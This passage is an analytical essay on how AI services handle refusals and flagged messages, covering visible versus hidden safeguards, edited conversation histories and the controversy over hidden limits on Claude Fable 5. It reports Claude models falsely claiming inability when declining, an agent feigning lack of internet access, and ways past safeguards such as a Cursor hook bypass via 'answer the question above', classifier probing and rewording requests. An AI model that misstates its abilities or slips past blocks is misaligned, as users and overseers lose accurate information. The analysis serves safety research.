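Operators can offer an alternative without explaining the rule. In an OpenAI example close to the student's case, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines without giving a reason, then offers to explain how to appeal an insurance decision, find a patient advocate or approach the hospital's billing department. OpenAI considers a bare refusal a mistake here because the user's underlying goal is acceptable. A would-be forger also learns nothing from the offer about how the system detects requests for forgery.

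### Saying "can't" instead of "won't"

A refusal can be visible and still mislead. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 post on the company's alignment research blog, begins with a parent who doesn't want to give a toddler more raisins and says there are none left. The child learns that no more raisins are coming but gets a false reason. The post describes Claude models behaving similarly.

The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, "morality aside", it was "physically" able to draw various pleasant and unpleasant subjects in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). They told it that it didn't have to draw anything. The model said that it could draw a cat, a mango and a person skiing. When the subject was a bomb, tear gas or one person bullying another, it said that it had no ability to make ASCII art at all. It also said that it could draw a cute puppy but not a "demonic half-starved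 zombie puppy".

About three quarters of the pairs they tried produced this switch, and none produced the opposite one. The post shows only selected examples and does not give the total number of pairs. The answers were also less clear-cut than this summary suggests. For example, when asked about drawing two friends, the model answered yes but added that it could not generate new ASCII art.

In a second test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the top project on a given subject. The model listed projects about delicious fish and robins singing, but for rotten fish and robins fighting it said that it could not search GitHub. It had no internet access, so the refusals were true and the lists were more misleading. The refusals are still suspicious because the model tended to mention this limitation only when the subject was unpleasant.

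The post's third example is an anecdote about an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. One of the researchers had spent hours watching it browse the web and edit files. When the researcher asked a fresh copy to find photos of the researcher online, it replied that it could not access the internet. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser, and the model clicked on the text editor next to Firefox.

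Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often models give false reasons for refusing, or why. The researchers suspect that the word "physically" made Claude 3 Sonnet unsure of its abilities, in which case its answers may have been confused rather than deceptive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the pattern with ASCII art, and all of these models are now several generations old. The study shows that a model can give a false reason for refusing, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do so.

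False claims of inability undermine some of the benefits of refusing openly. A user who reads that Claude cannot make ASCII art still knows to look elsewhere, but has no reason to challenge the refusal because they believe Claude lacks the ability. They may also give up on harmless requests, such as an ASCII drawing of a cat. Anthropic is also concerned about safety testing, because it could release a model with too few safeguards if the model denies having a dangerous ability.

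In everyday English, "can't" often means "am not allowed to", and OpenAI's recommended refusals use it this way. OpenAI approves of "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", though the model is plainly able to. It rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because the tone might seem judgmental. Most readers will probably understand the approved sentence as a rule, since it names the forbidden content. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is more ambiguous, especially as OpenAI's models also use "can't" when a photo is too blurry to read. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

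### Flat refusals, partial answers and redirection

In the simplest visible refusal, the system declines and adds nothing more. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, gives "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. Models from GPT-5 onwards usually give what OpenAI calls a safe completion. They briefly explain why they can't answer in full, then provide as much useful help as the rules allow, whether a partial answer, a redirection to something safer, or both. Flat refusals remain appropriate in some cases, such as when users openly say they intend to do something illegal.

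With a safe completion, the model has to decide both whether to answer and how much it can safely say. If asked about methamphetamine, for instance, it can describe the drug, its dangers and its legal status in general terms, but it should leave out the exact quantities, temperatures and times that would let someone make it.

The user's stated purpose also matters. OpenAI gives several examples about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre:

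- A user who only asks for its volume gets the answer, because mentioning a bomb is not a request for help in building one.
- A user who wants to build the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives gets a refusal, although the calculation is school geometry. OpenAI says that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. It also rejects a reply that refuses to help with the bomb and then supplies the formula anyway.
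- A user who asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated version gets a safe completion. The model declines to give instructions for a weapon and describes how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics.

The last two examples are hard to reconcile. Someone who asks for building steps seems at least as worrying as someone who asks for a volume, yet gets a longer and friendlier reply. OpenAI's distinction depends on whether the user has said they intend to build the bomb, which a careful bomb-maker would not say. The redirection may also be of little use, since few people who ask about detonators want to learn about robotics.

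Partial answers are closer to hidden degradation than flat refusals are. If a user asks for a sexually explicit story, OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't write explicit content and then offer a milder version. Without that sentence, the user might assume that the milder story was the best the model could write. One sentence is enough here because the user can easily see what is missing.

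Partial answers to technical questions are harder to label. If a model leaves several details out of a long explanation of laboratory safety, a general warning at the top won't show the reader where the gaps are, and the reader might follow the remaining steps as though they were complete. Marking each gap would show someone with bad intentions which details to look for. In such cases, a flat refusal may be more honest than a partial answer, and safer for the person who would have relied on it.

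### How Anthropic's interface reports a refusal

When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, there is no reply in which to explain the refusal, so the developer's software needs another way to detect it. Anthropic sends back a response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, along with one of five categories and a short explanation, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output.

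| Category | What the request might involve | Charge if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or other help with cyberattacks | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Copying the model's internal reasoning into its reply | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas covered by the usage policy | No |

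The `frontier_llm` category covers the area where Fable 5 would originally have weakened its answers without notice. Developers now receive a named refusal instead.

Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies them in the categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. Such charges give operators another way to discourage probing, since they can refuse openly and still make repeated attempts expensive. The drawback is that a developer is also charged when a harmless request triggers one of these classifiers.

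Some refusals fit no named category. The category and explanation are then both empty, so the developer learns that a classifier refused the request but not why. Even a correct category can confuse the user. The instruction that triggers a `reasoning_extraction` refusal is sometimes in the developer's standing instructions or a tool description, so a user who saw the explanation would not know what they had done wrong. Anthropic does tell developers what they can ask for instead, such as a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it.

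Developers can also set up a fallback, either by letting Anthropic choose the second model or by listing up to three models themselves. The response then identifies the model that answered and includes a marker showing the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal.

If the first model has already started writing, the handover depends on how the reply is displayed. When the reply appears on the screen as it is written, the second model continues from the existing text, and the marker appears where the models change. When the software waits for the complete reply, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and the second model starts again.

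For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system stores which model answered and can send later turns in that conversation straight to that model. These replies carry no marker, because no model refused on that turn. A developer who relies on the marker to trigger a notice would therefore inform the user only once, even though the second, possibly less capable model continued to answer. To keep the user informed, the developer has to check the model's name on every turn.

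Developers can also miss refusals. Anthropic's system reports a refusal as a successful response, so a tool that tracks only errors will never detect one. The company advises developers to count refusals and fallbacks separately and to set an alert for any gap. A gap means that some requests were refused and no second model answered them.

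## How removal and refusal change what the model reads next

At turn five of the example conversation, the student asks what to do about Friday. The information available to the model depends on how the chat software handled turn three. The model reads the notice shown on the student's screen only if the software also adds it to the history, so an operator can tell the student what happened to the message without giving the model that information.

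### What each response leaves in the history

Deleting a flagged message takes little code, but later turns may depend on it. Suppose a student mentions sleeping badly, and a slow check flags the message only after the model has answered. Deleting the message leaves a reply that begins "I'm sorry you've slept so badly", with nothing before it about sleep. When the model next reads the history, it may guess what the student said or ignore the remark.

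Deletion can also disrupt the order of turns. A chat normally alternates between user and model, so deleting only a user message from the middle leaves two model replies side by side. Huang, Choshen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested shortened histories in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). In one version, they kept the alternation by replacing each earlier reply with a short placeholder. A developer could instead delete both the flagged message and its reply, which keeps the order but loses more of the conversation.

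Lost facts are harder to recover. The model can still read about the deadline in turn one, but not about the sleepless weeks, which the student mentions only in turn three.

Keeping the refused turn avoids all this, and if the model itself declined, the conversation can continue. But if a classifier blocked the request, the old turn will probably trigger the classifier again at turn five. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops talking to it.

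Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn or to clear the history, none of which requires hiding the change from the user. In a September 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic also told developers to write a message for the user, because its interface did not supply one. The current version still recommends a user-friendly message. Its sample code clears the entire history and prints "Conversation reset due to refusal".

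The notice to the user should mention the reset, because a refusal alone does not reveal it.

### A blocked message that the model could still read

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets customers attach a script, called a hook, that inspects each prompt and blocks any that break their rules. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Blocked messages (BeforeSubmitPrompt hook returns continue: false)*, a user showed that blocked prompts stayed in the history.

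The user set the hook to block any message containing the word "basketball", then asked who the best basketball player in history was. Cursor blocked the question. The user then typed "answer the question above", and the model answered it. The new message didn't contain "basketball", so the hook didn't block it, and Cursor sent the blocked question with it as part of the history.

A reply on behalf of Cursor called this a known bug and suggested starting a new chat after each block. The user objected that the agent would then lose everything it had learned about the task.

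The basketball question is harmless, but a company might use the same hook to keep passwords or customer records from an outside AI provider. With this bug, a blocked password would go to the provider with the employee's next message. The visible block would make the leak worse, because an employee who believed the password had never been sent would have no reason to change it.

The user also wanted the agent to learn why a message had been blocked, so that it could try something acceptable. Deleting the message without a trace would fix the leak, but the agent would not learn the reason. A removal marker that gives the reason would do both.

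### When a check stops a reply halfway

When a check stops a reply partway and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model continues from the fragment if the reply was streamed (shown as it was written). Otherwise, it starts again. Anthropic passes on only the visible text of a streamed reply, so the fallback model has to finish an argument without the reasoning the first model used to plan it.

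The joined reply then becomes part of the history, and the developer has to send it back at the next turn with the text from both models and the marker between them in its original position. The developer should delete the first model's reasoning and any tool requests that never received a result. Otherwise the next request could contain half-finished work that no model will complete.

Later turns may stay with the second model because the flagged request is still in the history. If they went back to the first model, its classifier would probably decline again, and the developer could pay for another failed attempt. Anthropic recognises the conversation by storing a hash, a short code computed from the text, and not the messages themselves. This routing is not guaranteed, so a later turn may go back to the first model at any time.

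After one flagged message, the student could get essay advice from a weaker model for an evening. Removing turn three from the history would remove the reason for the switch, but the model would no longer be able to read the rest of that message either.

### How an earlier refusal affects the next answer

Even when no classifier is involved, a refusal in the conversation history can change how the model responds to the next request. Jordan (2026) tested this on nine models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The title refers to a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, accepts the refusal, and then asks for what they actually wanted.

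Each of Jordan's 60 test questions asked for an unfavourable opinion about a type of institution, such as which institution now operating deserves a particular criticism. Each also had a larger version, which asked the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Jordan put each smaller question to the models ten times on its own, ten times after a harmless factual question and ten times after the larger version, which the models nearly always declined. The table shows how often five of the models answered the smaller question.

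| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The same history made Opus 5 more than twice as likely to answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certain not to answer. An operator who keeps refusals in context can't assume they make a model stricter or more lenient.

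Jordan also tested an earlier refused request on an unrelated topic, which is closer to what happens when a user moves on after a refusal. This lowered the answer rate significantly on five models, by roughly 12 to 30 points, and raised it by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. The drops may have little to do with refusal itself, since a harmless earlier question also lowered the rate on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points.

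These results come from one narrow type of question. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to answer after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 answered 13.3 points less often.

Rewording the request worked far better. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content and reworded each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. This supports Anthropic's advice to rephrase a refused turn, but the reworded requests ask for something different, so a user who needed the instructions would still not have them.

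A refusal in the history does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves medically. The first answer was safe in 2,915 of them, but 61.4% of these later included unsafe guidance, usually at the first follow-up. At that follow-up, questions comparing the user with other people drew an unsafe answer 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about getting the medicine. Like "answer the question above" in Cursor, an innocent-looking follow-up can draw on a dangerous request still in the context. Removing the request might prevent this, though *TAF-MED* does not report testing it.

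Honest users also need the model to see their earlier request. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) examines people who ask alarming questions for ordinary reasons. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 such conversations with 14 models and measured how much of the harmless information the user needed appeared in the replies.

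The first reply supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of what the user asked for, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, the total was between 37.0% and 75.2% when the user explained their purpose, and between 15.3% and 49.6% when the user only protested, reworded the request or said things like "I see". The explanations made the difference, and a model can't make sense of one like "it's for a marketing course" if the original question has been removed from the conversation.

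The downside was that the most harmful reply in each conversation was worse than the first one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, since a longer conversation has more chances to produce a harmful reply.

### Experiments on edited histories

Removing text from a conversation's history can also help the model. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks, including maths problems, coding and database queries, in pieces over several turns. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged".

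Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out. On pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall, while the other four models improved.

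The gain came from removing the model's earlier replies, which had been hindering it, and not from shortening the input. When Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement matched the length of the original reply, they got almost the same result.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than when it was given the same task all at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. However, more than half of the individual replacements did not change the result, and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's position did not reliably predict whether replacing it would matter. The effects also varied by chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. An operator who deletes a turn would therefore find it hard to predict the effect,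 even in tasks with clear right answers.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of shortening 350 real conversations. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, and used GPT-5 to judge which answers were better. GPT-5's choices matched those of one of the researchers in 74 of 80 sampled quality judgements.

| What the model received besides the latest message | Result compared with the full history |
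|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous message and its reply | Often as good |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Summaries helped partly because models with the full history tended to rehash their old answers. In about 14% of the turns that Huang and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 had carried over something unhelpful from an earlier reply, such as a bug or an invented fact. In the 96 cases from the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time.

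Summaries may not be worthwhile for agents that work through long tasks. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested software agents on repairing real bugs. Leaving out older tool output halved the cost compared with keeping all of it, and the agents solved about as many tasks as they did with model-written summaries.

These results are weak support for deleting flagged messages because, except for the shortest versions in Huang and colleagues' test, all the edits removed the model's replies or tool output and kept the user's words. A model can often work out a deleted answer again, but not a fact that only the user could supply, such as that the student has hardly slept. The version with no history did much worse, even though 36.4% of messages made sense on their own.

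### Whether models notice missing or altered text

If a model could tell that something was missing, it could ask the student about it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in its easiest form by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were gone. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

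The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and false reports. No model scored above 40% on the code. In a reverse test, three of the models had to find lines that the researchers had inserted, and they scored close to 99.5% on poems. Fu and colleagues suspect the models' design is responsible, since a model works by giving weight to parts of its input and there is nothing in a gap to weight.

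When the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, the models' performance improved by 35.7% on average. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the marker shows the model where to look. The models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But a chat model has a harder task, since it has no original to compare with the edited history.

Models that check clinical notes written by AI seem to have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), 32.2% of suspected wrong doses survived verification, compared with 6.1% of suspected omissions. Markers can't help such a checker, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission. A chat operator can mark the gap because it made the deletion and knows where it is.

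Altered text is a different problem from deleted text, because the model has something to examine. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited the models' side of a conversation to include words they had not written. The researchers chose harmless questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and made the model appear to have said the opposite. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

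Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions and never raised a false alarm. It did worst when the researchers had invented a complete earlier reply, the closest match to an operator rewriting the conversation history. In 28% of those cases, the model went back to its usual preference without identifying the reply as inserted, so a user would see the preference change without explanation.

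The test probably understates what models can do, since the researchers switched off the models' reasoning for the question. With more encouragement, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It also used clues unrelated to the content. In one set of transcripts, it cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages, so careless editing may be easier to detect than skilful editing.

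Models can also apologise for text they never wrote. In Huang and colleagues' filler experiment, GPT-5.2 apologised in one reply for its earlier answers, calling them "unrelated garbage text". If an operator inserts a reply in the model's name, the model could apologise for that too, and the user would not know what the apology referred to.

### Hidden limits and signs of distress

An operator can also weaken a model while it is running without changing the conversation. Anthropic did this with its original hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Section 7.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how these limits affected the model. The card also covers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

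Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic describes the result as "apparent distress". The company then tracked distress by looking for outward signs in the model's behaviour and by using probes to check its internal activity for patterns associated with distress. It found no increase in distress in the launched version compared with the model without these restrictions.

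Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the restrictions and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, in which a less capable model takes over flagged requests, to the original version, but still expressed some concerns. The section contains no figures for these findings.

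The reasoning failures are the strongest part of this evidence because people can observe them without trusting the model's account of itself. They also matter to users. A limit meant to make answers less effective on one subject had disrupted the model's thinking, and if the safeguard had been hidden, the user would have had no indication of why.

The stated preference is much harder to interpret. It shows which option the model chose when Anthropic described both, and the reasons the model gave might point to real faults in the design. The preference can't show that the model feels anything, or that it would give the same answer in another setting. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked the company to check them against the model's internal states.

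That scepticism has some basis. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points to another of Anthropic's tests, in which probes registered more joy and less fear when a question came with an introduction from the company's welfare team. The post suggests that training may have taught the model to show positive emotions when it recognises a test. It also offers a kinder explanation, that the model may infer from the introduction that there is no distressed user to worry about.

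The same post rejects Anthropic's finding on the launched version. It argues that such limits are obviously distressing to Claude, so a measurement that found no increase in distress must have missed something. This assumes what the measurement was meant to test. A probe could miss distress, but finding no increase is not evidence that it did.

The preference is also weak evidence about secrecy in particular, because the replacement differs from the original in at least two ways. The user learns about the switch, and Anthropic no longer alters the model's abilities while it works. Mythos 5 might have preferred the replacement for either reason. None of this applies directly to silent deletion, in which the model works normally on an incomplete history.

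### Three ways to fill the gap at turn three

If the operator removes the student's message, it has to decide what to put in its place. The table compares three options and the answer each would probably produce.

| What replaces turn three | What the model learns from it | Probable answer about Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | A timetable for finishing the essay |
| "[Message removed: part of it broke a rule.]" | That the student said something it can't read | A timetable, perhaps with a question about what the student needed |
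| "The student has hardly slept for weeks and cannot cope. They also asked for help that this service does not give." | The facts that matter for the next answer | Concern about the exhaustion, and advice to ask the teacher for more time |

Full deletion suits text the conversation doesn't need, such as an instruction a stranger planted in a web page. But it is the worst choice here, because it gives the model no reason to ask for more.

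The marker is easy to add and hard to get wrong, but its wording matters. "Request for a forged document removed" would be accurate, but it would present the student to the model as a cheat and leave out the exhaustion. Jordan's results suggest that such a reminder would also affect later answers differently from model to model.

The summary gives the model the most information, and Huang and colleagues' results are encouraging, although they summarised only the model's replies. But if another model writes the summary, it has to read the flagged text and could follow instructions hidden there. It might also omit the sleeplessness, leaving a summary that seems complete but isn't. A summary that described the forgery request in detail could set off the classifier again.

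A summary also attributes words to the student that they did not write, so the student should be able to see and correct it. The operator could instead show the student which sentence broke the rule and invite them to resend the message without it, so that the model reads about the sleepless weeks in the student's own words.

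## Whether secrecy makes safeguards harder to evade

If an operator shows the student which sentence broke the rule, it must also show it to people who want to get a forbidden request past the classifier. Anthropic gave a version of this argument in June 2026 for hiding one set of limits on Claude Fable 5. Within two days it apologised and promised to make them visible.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

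When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could trigger a visible fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8. So could attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips, were subject to different safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card, in a passage Willison quoted, that these "will not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

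Anthropic named three ways of weakening an answer. It could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it runs (steering), or change part of the model with a small amount of extra training. Altering the prompt is closest to silent deletion, because the model then reads something other than what the user wrote.

Anthropic restricted this work in the first place because it feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people who are willing to break it. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company later clarified that it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, who have little to fear from losing an account.

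Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they came from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. By 11 June the company had said it "made the wrong tradeoff", announced a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 for flagged requests, and revised the system card. The revised card describes the old design only where it discusses the model's reaction to it.

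Users had little time to try the new version. Access to Fable 5 stopped on 12 June because of an unrelated US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The model was available again by early August, but the interruption makes it hard to compare the safeguards' performance before and after the change.

### What a visible refusal reveals

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

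A single refusal notice reveals little to someone probing the system, but a person who can send thousands of messages can slowly work out which ones the classifier will flag. thezvi compares the notice to an oracle, something that answers the same yes-or-no question as often as anyone asks it.

An operator can respond by also blocking messages that come close to the forbidden subject. Anthropic calls this extra area a safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that messages in the margin are very likely harmless, but the company blocks them out of caution. A wide margin therefore blocks messages from honest people who work near a forbidden subject. If nobody can tell when the classifier has acted, the operator can keep the margin narrow and avoid blocking most of these people.

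Even thezvi, who rejects the secrecy, acknowledges this benefit. Judged only by the answers users received, thezvi writes, the hidden design was the friendliest one that met Anthropic's requirements.

Secrecy works less well when the person probing can recognise a weakened answer. The Fable 5 limits were aimed at people who build language models for a living. They test the code they are given, and many can compare it with code from other models. One bad answer would not show them that the model had been limited, since every model makes mistakes, but a consistent pattern might. Secrecy would have made probing slower and less certain without preventing it.

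Customers have also noticed unannounced changes without looking for them. In February 2026 a paying user of OpenAI's coding tool reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on logging and found that an older model was answering. The post does not establish why. OpenAI did reroute some users whose activity its cybersecurity checks had flagged, and a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes its plan to start notifying them. If one customer with no special reason for suspicion could detect a hidden fallback in an afternoon, a well-funded laboratory probably could too.

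Visible safeguards can be hard to break. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers were visible from the start, and after tests by its own staff and by outsiders, Anthropic judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) for the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it accepted many false positives to make the safeguards this strong. Even so, these findings are some evidence that a safeguard can be strong without being secret. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits too soon for anyone to learn whether they would have been harder to evade.

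### From weakened answers to deleted messages

The Fable 5 limits used hidden degradation, not deletion. Silent deletion is worse at keeping a rule secret, because the reply can't address whatever the operator removed.

In the example conversation, a student who asks for a forged note and gets a reply only about the essay outline can see that the note is missing. Someone testing the classifier would conclude that the request was flagged, and so learn nearly as much as from a refusal. A student who isn't testing it is more likely to think the chatbot overlooked the request. Secrecy therefore works better on people who aren't trying to evade the safeguard than on people who are.

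Deletion would be harder to spot if the operator cut one sentence from a long message and the rest still made sense. But a person who wrote that sentence on purpose would still be looking for a response to it.

Anthropic's argument about narrow targeting is therefore weaker for silent deletion than for silently weakened answers, the case it was made for. Secrecy has the same drawbacks in both cases, since users who don't know that the system intervened can't report mistakes, and researchers who don't know can't account for the intervention.

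### What the critics objected to

Much of the anger was about the secrecy. According to Data Science Dojo, alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss papers, objected that users can see where the boundary is when a model refuses, and can judge the difference in quality when they are switched to another model, but can do neither when the model is silently degraded. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. By thezvi's account, Ball thought Anthropic quickly did the right thing once it realised how much people cared.

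Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had no visible classifier for AI research when it had one for cybersecurity and biology. Lambert found the visible safeguards frustrating but consistent, and thought the company was within its rights to use them. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to its user "categorically misaligned".

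thezvi answers Anthropic on its own terms, by accepting that secrecy permits narrower targeting and then counting who else pays for it. Suppose that hidden limits affect 0.03% of queries but make people worry about 3% of them, in perhaps a tenth or a half of all organisations. Every odd answer about machine learning then looks like possible sabotage. A visible fallback that triggered ten times as often, on 0.3% of queries, would do less damage, because everyone else would know that it hadn't happened to them. The figures for worry are invented, so the comparison shows only how the argument works. It is persuasive all the same, because Anthropic's estimate covered only the people it meant to affect.

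thezvi also points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, simply through training. That is true, but a trained-in weakness is at least there whenever someone tests the model. A weakness that a classifier switches on for certain requests may be absent from the test and present in the work.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was secret. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, told followers that a leading laboratory was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that research on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would suffer. Goldman quotes both. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wished Anthropic had dropped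 this category of refusals altogether.

Making the fallback visible does not resolve these people's objection. thezvi disagrees with them and thinks it reasonable for a company to stop rivals from using its best model to build competing ones. Anthropic has kept the restriction and extended it to Opus 5.5 with a similar classifier. It says this classifier applies to a small set of capabilities and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

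Visibility makes the disagreement easier to settle in particular cases. A medical researcher who suspects the restriction is catching work on Alzheimer's disease can now send the request and see which model answers. Under the original design, researchers could not have checked Neyshabur's fear or Anthropic's reassurance this way.

### Why most flags can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. The following figures are hypothetical.

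Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The classifier catches 95% of the prohibited messages, or 950, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 acceptable ones, or 4,995. Only about 16% of its 5,945 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, as the next table shows. The classifier catches the same 950 prohibited messages in every row.

| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | Number of mistakes | Share of flags that are right |
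|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 500 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |

Anthropic's case for secrecy looks strongest here. If hiding the classifier let an operator move from the middle row to the top one, about 4,500 fewer people would be mistakenly flagged. The hidden limits on Fable 5 were narrower still. They would have affected 0.03% of traffic, so even if every flag had been wrong, there would have been only 300 mistakes per million messages.

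But outsiders had no source for the 0.03% figure except Anthropic. thezvi saw many people insist that the true figure must be far higher, and nobody could prove them wrong.

In the example, silence would leave 4,995 people with a poor answer and no idea that a classifier was responsible. The operator would lose information too. If 2% of the wrongly flagged users complained after seeing a notice, the operator would receive about 100 reports that identified the classifier as the problem. After a hidden intervention, the same people might still complain, but about a bad answer, and staff would have to work out which of all the complaints about bad answers involved a flag.

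Without these reports, an operator can still have staff review a random sample of flagged messages. In a sample of 200, they should find about 32 correct flags and 168 mistakes. This method is sound, and careful operators would use it whether or not they notified anyone. But reviewers see only the text, so they may judge a toxicologist's question about a poison to be correctly flagged unless the toxicologist explains why they asked. Reviewers also apply the operator's interpretation of the rule, which may itself be wrong.

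When Anthropic made the Fable 5 fallback visible, it told users how to report errors. They could use a feedback command in its coding tool, click thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, or submit an appeal form for requests sent through the developer interface. The company says these reports help it tune the classifiers. Errors would be harder for users to report if the fallback were hidden.

Reports leave out the 50 prohibited messages that the classifier missed, because someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to mention it. Complaints therefore push an operator towards loosening its rules, and the operator has to look for misses by other means.

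### False positives since the reversal

Anthropic warned in June that visible safeguards would temporarily mean more false positives. Its visible classifiers were already broad. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but the remainder could still be many sessions.

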